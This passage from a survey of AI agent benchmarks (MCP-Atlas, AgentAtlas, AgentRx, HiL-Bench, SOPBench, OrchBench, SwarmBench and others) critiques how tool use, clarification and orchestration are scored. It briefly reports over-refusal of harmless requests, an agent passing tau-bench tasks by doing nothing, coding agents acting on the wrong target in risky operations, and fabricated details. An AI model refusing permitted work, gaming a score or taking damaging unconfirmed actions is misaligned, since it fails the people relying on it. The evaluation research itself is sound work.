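Roig first tried using language models to analyse the runs. The models' reports sounded plausible and cited specific runs, but researchers who checked them found they weren't always accurate. Those runs were typically tens of thousands of tokens long. ToolFailBench runs are far shorter, so their automated labels are probably more trustworthy.

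### Longer tasks on real servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with real services such as GitHub, Notion and Google Maps. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools.) On average, a task offers 15 tools and requires about four, and the request names none of them. A language model compares the final answer with a list of factual claims, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit. Pass rates ranged from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Meta's Muse Spark.

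For each of the roughly 6,900 failures, a language model then chose the main cause from 11 categories. The table compares these categories with ToolFailBench's labels. The percentages are shares of failures, and those for ToolFailBench are averaged over the 19 models.

| Fault | ToolFailBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| No valid call to the right tool | Tool-Skip, 77% | no tool use, 10.5%; wrong tool, 9.0%; wrong parameters, 6.9% |
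| Result unused, misread or wrongly combined | Result-Ignore, 19% | misread result, 7.6%; faulty synthesis, 12.0% |
| Invented details | Output-Fabrication, 4% | hallucinated fact, 4.1% |
| Other faults | no label on tool tasks | stopping early, 18.7%; misunderstanding the task, 15.1%; poor recovery from errors, 10.3%; faulty logic, 4.1%; ignoring a condition, 1.7% |

About half of the MCP-Atlas failures fall in the last row. The categories match only roughly. For example, faulty synthesis includes averaging the wrong column of a correctly retrieved table, which misuses the result rather than failing to use it. MCP-Atlas also diagnoses only failed runs, and an agent passes if it answers correctly from memory or if it gets four of five claims right and invents the fifth. ToolFailBench would label either fault on one of its tool tasks.

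Bandi and colleagues report that two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rarely stop early and instead tend to combine their evidence incorrectly. A change in how the diagnosing model applied the categories could also explain this pattern. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 come from three different developers, yet they have the three lowest shares of early stopping and wrong tools, and the three highest shares of faulty logic.

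### Whether short tasks predict long ones

Three models have results on both tests. The last row is each model's failure rate on MCP-Atlas multiplied by the share of its failures diagnosed as "no tool use".

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFailBench, clean tool use (%) | 76.5 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| ToolFailBench, Tool-Skip (%) | 18.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| MCP-Atlas, pass rate (%) | 40.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
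| MCP-Atlas, failed without using a tool (% of all tasks) | 15.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Haiku is only 3 points behind Sonnet on ToolFailBench but 19 points behind on MCP-Atlas, where it failed without using a tool about six times as often as Sonnet. One possible reason is that ToolFailBench's prompt specifies when to call a tool, while an MCP-Atlas agent has to work this out. Haiku also ran on MCP-Atlas without extended reasoning, while the other two models ran with it, which may have contributed to the gap. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap on MCP-Atlas is much larger than the ToolFailBench scores would suggest.

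Multiplying ToolFailBench success rates doesn't predict MCP-Atlas results either. If a long task were equivalent to four independent ToolFailBench tasks, Sonnet would get all four right about 40% of the time (0.793⁴). But it passes 59.5% of MCP-Atlas tasks, where an agent can retry a failed call and doesn't need every claim to be right.

### Good tool use with poor orchestration

Each ToolFailBench run has only one round of tool use, so the benchmark tests tool control but almost no orchestration. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on MCP-Atlas show the difference between the two. It passed 78.2% of the tasks. Only 1.6% of its failures involved answering without tools, but 43% came from stopping too early, for example after finding half of a two-part answer. Each value in such an answer can match what a tool returned, so a model with a perfect ToolFailBench score could still fail this way.

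## Scoring the decision to act, ask, stop or recover

ToolFailBench ends after one round of tool use, so it can't show whether an agent stops too early, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did on MCP-Atlas. Researchers have scored decisions like this either by describing a situation and asking a model to name the right move, or by letting an agent work and checking what it did. The first method takes few resources and can cover many kinds of decision, but it is less realistic.

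### Six control decisions

AgentAtlas, a May 2026 paper by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, distinguishes six decisions that an agent faces during a task. The examples below use the toner order from the first section.

| Decision | When it is right | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | the task is clear, authorised and safe | The price is 38 euros, so the agent orders. | acting too readily |
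| Ask | important information is missing | The office last bought two kinds of cartridge, so the agent asks which one to order. | asking unnecessarily |
| Refuse | the action is harmful or not allowed | The manager wants to use another department's card without permission. | refusing too much |
| Stop | the job is done or impossible, or more work would be redundant or unsafe | The order number arrives, and the agent reports it and ends. | looping |
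| Confirm | the task is possible but sensitive or irreversible | The shop accepts no returns, so the agent asks for approval first. | not noticing that an action is irreversible |
| Recover | something has gone wrong and needs repair | The order has the old office address, so the agent cancels it and orders again. | carrying on regardless |

The boundaries between these decisions aren't always clear. If the price has risen to 43 euros, the agent could ask whether the limit can change, or it could stop because the task is impossible as stated. Either would be reasonable, but a test with one correct label per situation has to mark one of them wrong.

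### How failed runs go wrong

AgentAtlas also has nine labels for failures in a trajectory. Mazaheri and Mazaheri write that they took these labels from AgentRx with minor wording changes, but the current AgentRx list is quite different. They describe AgentRx as having 115 annotated runs, but it now has 170, so the categories may have changed between versions.

For the current version of *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had human annotators read failed runs from τ-bench, a Microsoft system for diagnosing cloud incidents, a multi-agent web assistant called Magentic-One, and two earlier collections. The annotators marked every failure, then picked the critical one, the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered. In one run, an orchestrator's web-browsing agent failed, but the orchestrator recovered by switching to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only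 later, after an error involving a made-up file path. An earlier dataset had marked the web-browsing failure as the cause.

The table matches the two lists. The percentages are approximate shares of AgentRx's 170 critical failures, calculated from the figures for each group of runs.

| AgentAtlas label | Closest AgentRx category | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation failure | misinterpreting a tool's output | 31 |
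| Constraint violation | not following instructions or the plan | 24 |
| Goal misinterpretation | misreading the user's intent and planning wrongly | 8 |
| Wrong argument or target | invalid call, such as a missing argument | 1 |
| Wrong tool; failure to recover; looping; trusting malicious content; contaminated memory | no direct match | |
| No direct match | too little information from the user | 12 |
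| No direct match | inventing, altering or omitting information | 10 |
| No direct match | blocked by a safety policy or access restriction | 6 |
| No direct match | connection or system failure | 5 |
| No direct match | no tool exists for the request | 4 |

Invalid calls decided only one of the 170 runs, perhaps because an error message gives the agent a chance to try again. Misread output was the most common cause, and it usually produces no error message. Missing information decided 13 of the 39 τ-bench runs and 8 of the 42 cloud-incident runs, but none of the other 89, so the importance of asking depends heavily on the kind of work.

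Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89. AgentRx contains only failed runs, so its percentages don't show how often agents make the same mistakes and still succeed.

### What 15 benchmarks measure

Mazaheri and Mazaheri rated 15 benchmarks on six aspects of behaviour: control decisions, trajectory diagnosis, tool execution, security, memory and efficiency. A benchmark gets 2 if it scores the behaviour directly, 1 if its tasks may require the behaviour but the score doesn't isolate it, and 0 if it doesn't test it.

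| | Control | Trajectory | Tools | Security | Memory | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benchmarks rated 2, out of 15 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Only τ-bench and ToolSandbox, which tests tools whose results depend on earlier actions, got a 2 for control. Twelve benchmarks got a 1, and GAIA got a 0. The 1s for SWE-bench Verified and AssistantBench are consistent with the findings about both scores in earlier sections.

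The totals depend on which benchmarks Mazaheri and Mazaheri counted, and the paper gives two lists. The main text includes OSWorld-Human, WebVoyager and a study called "Ask or Assume?". The table of ratings omits these and instead has three security and safety benchmarks, all rated 2 for tool execution. OSWorld-Human measures efficiency directly, and under its strict count of steps the best computer-use agent's score falls from 42.5% to 17.4%. By the paper's rule, OSWorld-Human should get a 2 for efficiency, so the finding that no benchmark covers efficiency strongly holds only because the table leaves it out.

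Mazaheri and Mazaheri also misread a result from CCBench, a coding benchmark on which Anthropic's Claude Code scores between 21.9% and 72.7%. They attribute this range to the combination of software version and scaffold, but the entries use four different models, from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 at the bottom to Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The models alone could account for the range, so it is not evidence of a scaffold effect.

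### Taking away the list of labels

Mazaheri and Mazaheri had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,342 short items with correct answers to test whether models can recognise good and bad control. In 684 of them, the model being tested reads a situation and names the right control decision. In another 400, it reads a short trajectory and identifies what went wrong, if anything. The other 258 test whether it can still use tools sensibly when their output may contain malicious instructions.

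Eight models answered every item under two prompts. One prompt listed the possible labels, and the other asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words. A program converted the free-text answers into labels by searching for particular strings. If it found none, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the closest label.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the four closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the four with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4. The last two rows show how often the models chose to act on harmless requests in the security items.

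| | With the list | Without it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control decision, closed models | 92.3 | 88.4 | −3.9 |
| Control decision, open models | 84.0 | 77.8 | −6.2 |
| Type of failure, closed models | 89.5 | 59.0 | −30.5 |
| Type of failure, open models | 85.7 | 54.3 | −31.4 |
| Acting on harmless requests, closed models | 68.7 | 24.8 | −43.9 |
| Acting on harmless requests, open models | 53.7 | 59.9 | +6.2 |

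Without a list of labels in the prompt, every model became 14 to 40 points worse at naming the type of failure, so part of the apparent skill came from the prompt. The list identifies the distinctions that matter and turns an open question into multiple choice. Agents usually don't get such a list while working on a task.

The effect on control decisions was much smaller, between 1 and 11 points per model. Six of the eight models had a higher F1 on the "ask" label without the list. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording affects how well models appear to diagnose failures, but weaker evidence that it inflates their apparent judgment about what to do next.

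Even the large drop may reflect how the models worded their answers more than a failure to see the problem. Suppose an agent reads a price of 43 euros and orders anyway. With the list, a model picks "missed constraint". Without it, the model might write "it saw the price but ordered regardless", which is correct, but the program or Haiku could classify it as a misread observation. The models also had to say where the failure occurred, and without the list, the share of answers within one step of the marked location fell by only about 3 points on average. The trajectories were short, so getting within one step may have been easy, but the models apparently still noticed roughly where things went wrong.

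With the list, the models' accuracy on failure types ranged from 69% to 95%. Without it, all eight scored between 54% and 62%. The range might have narrowed because the step that converts answers to labels limited all the models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that this step mislabels 3–5% of answers, but they haven't measured the error rate. The conversion could also explain some of the 44-point drop in the security items. If a model writes that the agent should do the task but refuse the hidden instructions, a program that searches for "refuse" might count the whole answer as a refusal.

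The answer key is also uncertain, because Opus 4.7 wrote both the items and the answers, and no human-labelled sample exists to check them against. A high score may partly mean that a model labels items the way Opus does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score with the list on both control decisions and failure types, which fits this concern, although Google's Gemma 4 was less than a point behind it on failure types.

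Haiku's results also show that a score on described decisions may reveal little about behaviour. It named the right control decision 95% of the time, but on the security items it chose to act on only 28% of the harmless requests. In both cases it only labelled situations and had no tools to run or budget to spend. Mazaheri and Mazaheri present the experiment to demonstrate a method and don't offer the items as a benchmark.

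### Asking during a coding task

An agent in the standard SWE-bench set-up cannot ask anyone for clarification. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tested agents that could ask questions, using a version of SWE-bench Verified whose issues lack important details. In their scaffold, one agent explores the repository and edits the code while another watches for signs that information is missing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this two-agent design solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

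*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, gives more of the results.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Kimi K2.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete issue, no questions allowed | 54.8 | not given |
| Incomplete issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Incomplete issue, second agent watching for gaps | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Complete issue | 70.4 | 72.8 |

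The two-agent design scored 14.6 points higher than the baseline with no questions, closing nearly the whole gap between scores on incomplete and complete issues. Its gain over the single agent, from 61.2% to 69.4%, was smaller because the single agent could also ask questions. That 8.2-point difference measures the benefit of having a second agent spot gaps. The second agent also gives the problem a second look and uses more computation, either of which may have helped apart from any better questions.

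Sonnet's two-agent system asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks and solved 66% of those, compared with 77% of the tasks where it asked nothing. It asked mainly on harder tasks, so the lower rate doesn't show that asking did harm. The reported percentages let readers calculate how the agent without questions did on the same two groups.

| | Tasks | Solved without questions allowed | Solved by the two-agent system |
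|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where it asked | 344 | 153 (44%) | 227 (66%) |
| Tasks where it didn't ask | 156 | 121 (78%) | 120 (77%) |

All of the improvement came from tasks where the agent asked, which is good evidence that the questions, or the extra attention that came with them, were useful. It doesn't show that the agent was right not to ask on the other 156 tasks, since the agent failed 36 of them. Its score on those 156 tasks when given complete issues would show whether a question could have helped.

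Sonnet and Kimi K2.6 both scored 69.4%, but Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the tasks and asked more than three times as many in total as Sonnet. The outcome measure doesn't capture this difference, though a developer who had to answer the questions would probably prefer Sonnet.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), another test on incomplete SWE-bench issues, found that the kind of question also matters. Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked roughly four questions on average, mostly about things they couldn't find out for themselves. Qwen 3 asked six, including some about details that were in the code. It got more information from the user, but this didn't improve its results.

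SWE-bench Verified may understate the need to ask for missing details. The agent that couldn't ask still solved 54.8% of the tasks. Some of those tasks may not have depended on the missing details, and the model may have remembered others from training.

*HiL-Bench* avoids this problem by using coding and database tasks that an agent can't pass until it has resolved every missing detail. Trinh, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI report that agents with full information solve 80–90% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. With partial information and a tool for asking a human, they solve only about 30%. These results come from the SWE-agent scaffold, so other scaffolds might do better.

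HiL-Bench also scores the agent's questions. Recall is the share of missing details that the agent asks about, precision is the share of its questions that concern a missing detail, and Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. An agent can't score well by asking about everything, because low precision pulls down Ask-F1 even when recall is high. For example, if a task lacks five details and an agent uncovers four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or about 0.15.

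Better prompting or scaffolding can still improve the choice of questions. *CONTRA* (2026) argues that methods like the one in "Ask or Assume?" miss necessary questions because they leave the model to decide whether to ask. CONTRA first searches broadly for possible questions and then filters them. In its developers' tests with a limit of five questions per task, it had a higher F1 than "Ask or Assume?" with all four models, including GPT-5.5.

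### Checking risky actions by program

Asking matters more when a wrong guess could delete something. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests this with UnderSpecBench, which has 69 groups of tasks about running software systems, all based on real incidents. Within each group, the safe action stays the same, but the instructions vary in how clearly they state the goal and target and in how much damage a mistake could do.

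A program checks whether the agent did the safe thing, acted on the wrong target, or did more than it should have. If the agent did nothing, the benchmark records whether it asked for clarification, refused, put off the task, or returned nothing. τ-bench doesn't make this distinction, so an agent that did nothing could pass some of its tasks.

In tests of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, agents acted on the wrong target mostly when the instructions left the target unclear. Signs that a mistake would do more damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour. A careful human operator would probably check more often before an action that could take down a whole service. AgentAtlas calls the decision to check first "confirm".

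### Checking whether an agent followed the procedure

Some decisions are governed by a written rule, so a program can check them without a model as judge. SOPBench does this for customer service. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the SOPBench paper, describes an agent that books driving tests. The customer must be at least 16 and have passed a knowledge test. The agent reads these rules in its prompt, while a second copy of the system enforces them in code. A run must meet three conditions to pass.

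1. The agent never took an action that the rules forbade.
2. Its database matches the one from the system that enforces the rules.
3. It made every required check before the action, in an acceptable order.

Suppose the customer is 18 and has passed the knowledge test, but the agent books a slot without checking either fact. The booking is allowed and the database is correct, so the run would pass τ-bench's database comparison. SOPBench fails the run on the third condition because the agent was right only by chance and would also have booked a test for a 15-year-old.

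This is a process measure, but it largely avoids Anthropic's objection that requiring a fixed path penalises valid alternatives, because the checks are part of the job. Where the rules allow a choice, such as identifying a customer by password or by social security number, either is enough.

Li and colleagues created the test cases by varying which rules the customer satisfies, so the agent often has to decline. On the original 663 tasks, GPT-4o passed 69% and Llama 3.1 70B passed 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in banking (72%) but passed only 33% of the library tasks, so following one set of rules well didn't guarantee following another. When customers tried to talk the agent out of the rules, its pass rate in healthcare fell from 39% on the standard tasks to as low as 25%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, passed 92% of the standard healthcare tasks.

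Those scores are from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. The revised version, *SOPBench* (Li and colleagues, 2025), has grown to 167 tools, seven areas of customer service and more than 900 test cases. Its method needs rules precise enough to write as code, which is possible for an age limit but much harder for deciding whether a bug report is too vague to act on.

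## Scoring orchestration plans without running the workers

SOPBench can only score an agent that has already acted. *OrchBench* scores a plan for dividing up work before any workers carry it out, using a calculation in their place. Worker skill, broken tools and unreliable websites therefore can't affect the score, whereas they can when researchers add or remove orchestration around a working agent. But the score is only as reliable as the calculation, and the main evidence that it matches real runs comes from six models. Three other benchmarks keep more of the real work and measure orchestration in different ways.

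### From a task to a simulated run

OrchBench works in five steps.

1. A language model turns a real task, such as a question about a company's finances, into a graph of 10 to 1,000 subtasks. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first one's result. Every subtask gets a fixed duration, a fixed number of tokens, and a label for how much its result suffers when an agent shortens it.
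2. The model under test receives the whole graph, a limit on how much text each agent can hold, and a maximum of 100 agents. It writes a short set of rules saying which agents take which subtasks, which results pass between agents, and how much of each result to keep.
3. A program expands the rules into a full plan. If the plan is invalid, the model gets one chance to repair it before it scores zero.
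4. A simulator goes through the subtasks in order. Each one starts when its agent is free and all the results it needs are ready. An agent can reuse its own results at no cost, but passing a result to another agent takes tokens and time. If the plan omits a transfer that a subtask needs, the simulator counts that result at half its quality.
5. The simulator sets the quality of each subtask to the geometric mean of the qualities of the results it uses. It lowers this further if an agent runs out of room and has to shorten what it holds.

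The final score is the plain average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (quality + time efficiency + token efficiency) / 3

The quality score is the average quality of the subtasks at the end of the graph. Time efficiency is the length of the longest chain of dependent subtasks divided by the time the plan takes. Token efficiency is the number of tokens a single agent would use divided by the number the plan uses. Both efficiencies are capped at 1.

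Suppose one subtask looks up a toner price at shop A, another looks it up at shop B, and a third recommends a shop. Each subtask takes 50 units of time and 20,000 tokens. One agent handles shop A and the recommendation, and a second handles shop B, so the second agent has to send its price to the first. Sending it takes 1,000 tokens and one unit of time. The table leaves out the small overhead of starting each agent.

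| Plan | Quality | Time efficiency | Token efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, transfer omitted | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Two agents, transfer included | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One agent does everything | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

In the first plan, the recommendation uses one result of quality 1 and one that counts as 0.5. Their geometric mean is √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71. Including the transfer takes almost no extra resources and raises the score by 0.09.

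The example also shows a weakness of averaging the three numbers. The agent that recommends a shop without seeing one of the prices scores slightly higher than the slower agent that saw both, though most buyers would prefer the slower one. The geometric mean has a similar weakness because it treats every input as equally important. If a subtask uses ten results and the plan omits one, quality falls only to 0.93, even if the omitted result was the one that mattered.

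### Lost information and the number of agents

The table shows six of the nine models on graphs of 100 subtasks, with averages per plan.

| Model | Agents | Omitted transfers | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.573 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.5 | 5.5 | 0.651 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 6.3 | 0.650 | 0.558 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7 | 7.6 | 0.609 | 0.547 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.544 |
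| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini | 63.8 | 22.7 | 0.443 | 0.493 |

Gemini and Doubao used almost the same number of agents, but Doubao's plans left out far more transfers and had much lower quality. Across graphs of 10, 20, 50 and 100 subtasks, the correlation between quality and the share of needed transfers that a plan included ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. The correlation between quality and the number of agents ranged from −0.02, on the graphs of 100 subtasks, to 0.72, so the number of agents isn't always irrelevant.

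An experiment that capped the number of agents gives clearer evidence. Raising the cap from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number of agents that six models used, but hardly changed their scores. Extra agents helped most when each could hold little text. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per agent, teams averaged a quality of 0.73 and a single agent averaged 0.42. At 128,000 tokens the averages were almost equal, and the single agent did better in 82% of the individual comparisons. Teams kept a large lead only on the graphs with 100 subtasks.

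Transfers matter partly because the simulator's designers chose to halve the quality of a missing result. Without that penalty, the quality gap between Gemini and Doubao falls from 0.247 to 0.011. If a program fills in the omitted transfers and charges for them, the gap is 0.035. That program is easy to write because the graph already lists every dependency, so most of the difference comes from a task that a scaffold could take over. In a real project, nobody supplies the list, and the hard part is noticing that the purchasing agent needs to know about the 40-euro limit.

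Failing to apply one rule can also make a model omit many transfers at once. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.8 included 98% of the needed transfers on graphs of 500 subtasks but only 44% on graphs of 1,000, while Gemini included them all at both sizes.

### How well the simulation matches real runs

To validate the simulator, the researchers ran six models in Claude Code on tasks from MultiAgentBench and compared the quality of the results with the simulated scores. The correlation was 0.816, but it falls to 0.42 without Doubao and rises to 0.95 without GLM-5.1. With only six models, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be very strong or almost absent.

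Even a reliable correlation between simulated and real scores wouldn't show that the simulator had isolated planning. A stronger model may write better plans and also do the subtasks better, so both scores would rise together for two different reasons. Giving every model's plan to the same workers would separate the effect of planning from the effect of subtask skill.

The simulator didn't predict time or token use, which together make up two-thirds of the final score. Its estimates had correlations of −0.26 and −0.61 with the real figures. The researchers say that real time and token use depend too much on the scaffold to predict, and that the simulated figures are meant to test how a planner balances speed, cost and quality. That is a fair use, but the final score shouldn't be read as a forecast.

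A smaller experiment is more convincing because it changed only one thing. On 20 tasks, the researchers added one handoff that the simulator had picked as useful and left the rest of each plan unchanged. The average score in real runs, as graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. A comparison with a randomly picked handoff would show how much the simulator's choice contributed.

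Simulation also used 1.3% of the tokens and took about a tenth of the time of the real runs. The researchers recommend it for screening plans before testing them in real runs.

OrchBench doesn't test how well a planner splits a task, which is a central part of orchestration, because the subtasks are fixed in advance. The planner can give every subtask to one agent, but it can't merge, drop or add any. Some of the subtask graphs split tasks that hardly need it. In a sample of 70 graphs, 24 were rejected by at least one model judge, often for padding or repetition. One of the original questions was which district had the second-highest number of crimes and how many male clients it had. A few database queries could answer that, so a good orchestrator might not divide the task. The plan is also final before any work starts, so OrchBench doesn't test whether an agent can recover from a failure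 or knows when to stop.

### SwarmBench: the same workers for every orchestrator

SwarmBench, by Gao and colleagues, runs real sub-agents but gives every model under test the same ones to choose from. The main agent sees only part of the material and can't use tools or answer the task itself. It has to divide the task, write a role and instructions for each sub-agent, pick a model for each from a pool of six, and combine their results.

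There are eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. In one, the sub-agents download an average of 11 files from an artificial website full of drafts and near-duplicates, and a program checks the contents of each file. In another, the main agent sends scouts and carriers to find treasure chests on a hidden map.

GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 and came first in six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second with 43.5, and Qwen3-30B was last with 25.2. All the models had the same pool of workers, so these gaps come from the main agents, but not necessarily from their orchestration. Qwen3-30B was last or tied for last on seven tasks, yet it scored 69% on competition maths and came third of ten. A main agent that is good at maths can probably work out much of the solution while writing the instructions, even though the rules forbid it to answer, so the score on that task may reflect maths ability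 more than skill at managing workers.

Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. This fits OrchBench's finding that adding agents soon stops helping.

A language model judge also reads the record of each run and scores the main agent from 0 to 100 on decomposition, delegation and aggregation (combining the results). Aggregation scored lowest overall. If the judge's scores are sound, the models seem to be better at delegating work than at combining the results.

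Gao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 notes from earlier runs on SwarmBench. Its score for finding the causes of software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4. Across four tasks, the most useful notes described the strengths and weaknesses of the worker models. Because the notes came from the same benchmark, some of the gain may reflect familiarity with its tasks.

### DecisionBench: better choices and the same results

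*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about other models improves delegation. Its agents worked on tasks from GAIA, τ-bench and the function-calling test BFCL. An agent could hand all or part of a task to any of ten other models, which saw only the instructions the agent wrote. Eleven models took turns as the main agent, across 23,375 runs.

Delegation fidelity measures how often an agent hands work to the model with the best record for that kind of work. Choosing at random would score about 10%.

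| Information about the other models | GAIA (%) | τ-bench (%) | BFCL (%) | Fidelity (%) | Handovers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 69.5 | 53.6 | 14.2 | 339 |
| Statistics on past performance, on request | 40.8 | 69.4 | 53.9 | 29.5 | 122 |
| The same statistics, on request and in the prompt | 40.3 | 67.2 | 53.3 | 20.8 | 250 |
| Profiles by two language models, on request and in the prompt | 39.3 | 69.2 | 52.9 | 15.5 | 233 |
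| Profiles from public sources, on request and in the prompt | 39.5 | 69.6 | 53.1 | 7.5 | 227 |

Fidelity doubled when agents could look up the statistics, but task scores hardly moved. The researchers conclude that an outcome measure would miss real differences in orchestration. That is true of these results, but the scores may have stayed flat because agents delegated less even as they chose better. With the statistics on request, they made about 36 well-aimed handovers, compared with about 48 when they had no information. On τ-bench they almost never delegated, with 89 handovers in 7,260 runs.

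The rise in fidelity may not come only from the statistics. Agents in the four informed conditions also had instructions on when to delegate, which the uninformed agents lacked. The comparison between statistics on request and the same statistics in the prompt is less confounded, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, even if every handover were independent. Fidelity also covers only about a third of the handovers implied by the paper's delegation rates, perhaps because the others had no label for the kind of work.

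Gao and colleagues also estimated how much perfect delegation could raise the agent's score. They assumed that the agent passes each whole task to the model with the best record for the main skill involved, and that this model succeeds at its usual rate. The estimated scores were higher than the actual ones by 27 points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL.

Much of this unused potential is the gap between an average model and the best one. On GAIA, for example, MiniMax M2.5 would go from 17% to 80% by passing every task to a stronger model. That requires choosing a good model but almost no coordination, and a user could get the same benefit by starting with the stronger model. The estimate also assumes that the stronger model does as well with another agent's instructions as it did with the original task. However, splitting a task among several specialists could in principle beat the estimate,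 which allows only one handover.

### OrchestrationBench: comparing plans with human ones

*OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the step that OrchBench leaves out. The benchmark, from the Korean company Kakao, covers 17 areas of everyday services in English and Korean, with about 100 simulated tools. The main model has to divide a user's request into workflows and assign each step to a specialised sub-agent.

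For example, a user might want a flight to Seoul, a hotel near a conference centre, and the itinerary sent to the team. In the reference plan, the flight and the hotel are independent workflows, and sending the itinerary depends on both. The planning score uses graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that would turn the model's plan into the reference plan. The score is 1 minus this distance, after the distance is scaled to between 0 and 1. A plan that sends the itinerary without waiting for the hotel loses marks for the missing dependency.

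The usual objection to scoring plans against a fixed path is that a plan can differ from the reference and still work. Ahn and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding requests with several good solutions. This makes the scores fairer but also removes many of the requests that are hardest to plan.

They conclude that models differ much more in planning than in function calling. On the English tasks, planning scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.85 and function-calling scores from 0.53 to 0.89. However, the planning score counts unusable output as zero, while the function-calling score covers only successful calls. EXAONE 4.0 scored 0.06 for planning, but its usable plans scored 0.68 for structure. When only usable plans are counted, the models' structure scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, a narrower range than for function calling. Much of the spread in planning scores therefore comes from whether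 a model can write a plan in the required format.

A third score measures whether sub-agents call a tool when they should and hold back when information is missing or a request breaks a rule. The model Kanana 1.5 was right in 77% of the English cases even though it never correctly held back, because most cases required a call. By contrast, the agent on τ-bench earned points by doing nothing.

All three scores measure each step as if the earlier steps in the conversation had gone well. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on each step and still fail a whole task if an early mistake spoiled the later steps.

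### Whether fluency returns through the judge or the plan

| Benchmark | Source of the orchestration score | How writing can affect it | Comparison with human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrchBench | simulator | valid format; rules that cover every dependency | none reported for the plans |
| SwarmBench | language model reading the run | written reasoning, roles and instructions | correlations of 0.68 to 0.79 with one annotator |
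| DecisionBench | program checking which model the agent called | phrases that determine the label for the work | none reported for the labels |
| OrchestrationBench | distance from a human-written plan | valid format; set rules for splitting workflows | at least three people checked each scenario |

SwarmBench's process marks are the most likely to be influenced by how fluently a model writes. The judge's instructions describe decomposition and aggregation as implicit reasoning, so the judge has to infer them from what the main agent wrote and did. The top marks are for behaviour that is "explicit, targeted, well-structured". A model could therefore gain marks by describing its sub-agents' roles impressively, or lose them by writing little even if it plans well.

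The human data don't rule out the possibility that polished reasoning impresses the judge. One annotator scored 50 runs of each task, and the scores correlated fairly well with the judge's. But without a second annotator, we can't tell how closely people agree, and the same polished reasoning may impress a person too. Researchers could test the judge directly by rewording the agent's reasoning, leaving its actions unchanged, and seeing whether the judge's scores change. SwarmBench's file-download and treasure-hunt scores avoid the problem because a program checks the result.

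OrchestrationBench scores plans with a program and uses language models as judges only for the values in tool calls, when simpler checks can't settle whether a value is right. The judges' agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.63, which is sometimes enough to trust an average score. All three judges belong to model families that the benchmark tests.

DecisionBench uses fixed rules to label the kind of work done in each step. For instance, if an agent on τ-bench writes "please confirm", DecisionBench labels the step as following company policy. When a language model described 200 steps in its own words, 94.5% of its descriptions fit one of the seven labels. This suggests that the labels cover most of what agents do, but not that the rules assign the right label to each step.

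OrchBench and DecisionBench largely exclude fluency from their scores by ignoring what agents tell one another. An OrchBench plan might specify passing on 95% of a result, and the simulator then counts almost all of the result's value as preserved. But a real summary could keep 95% of the text and omit the 40-euro limit. DecisionBench would also give full marks for calling the right model, even if the instructions omitted the limit.
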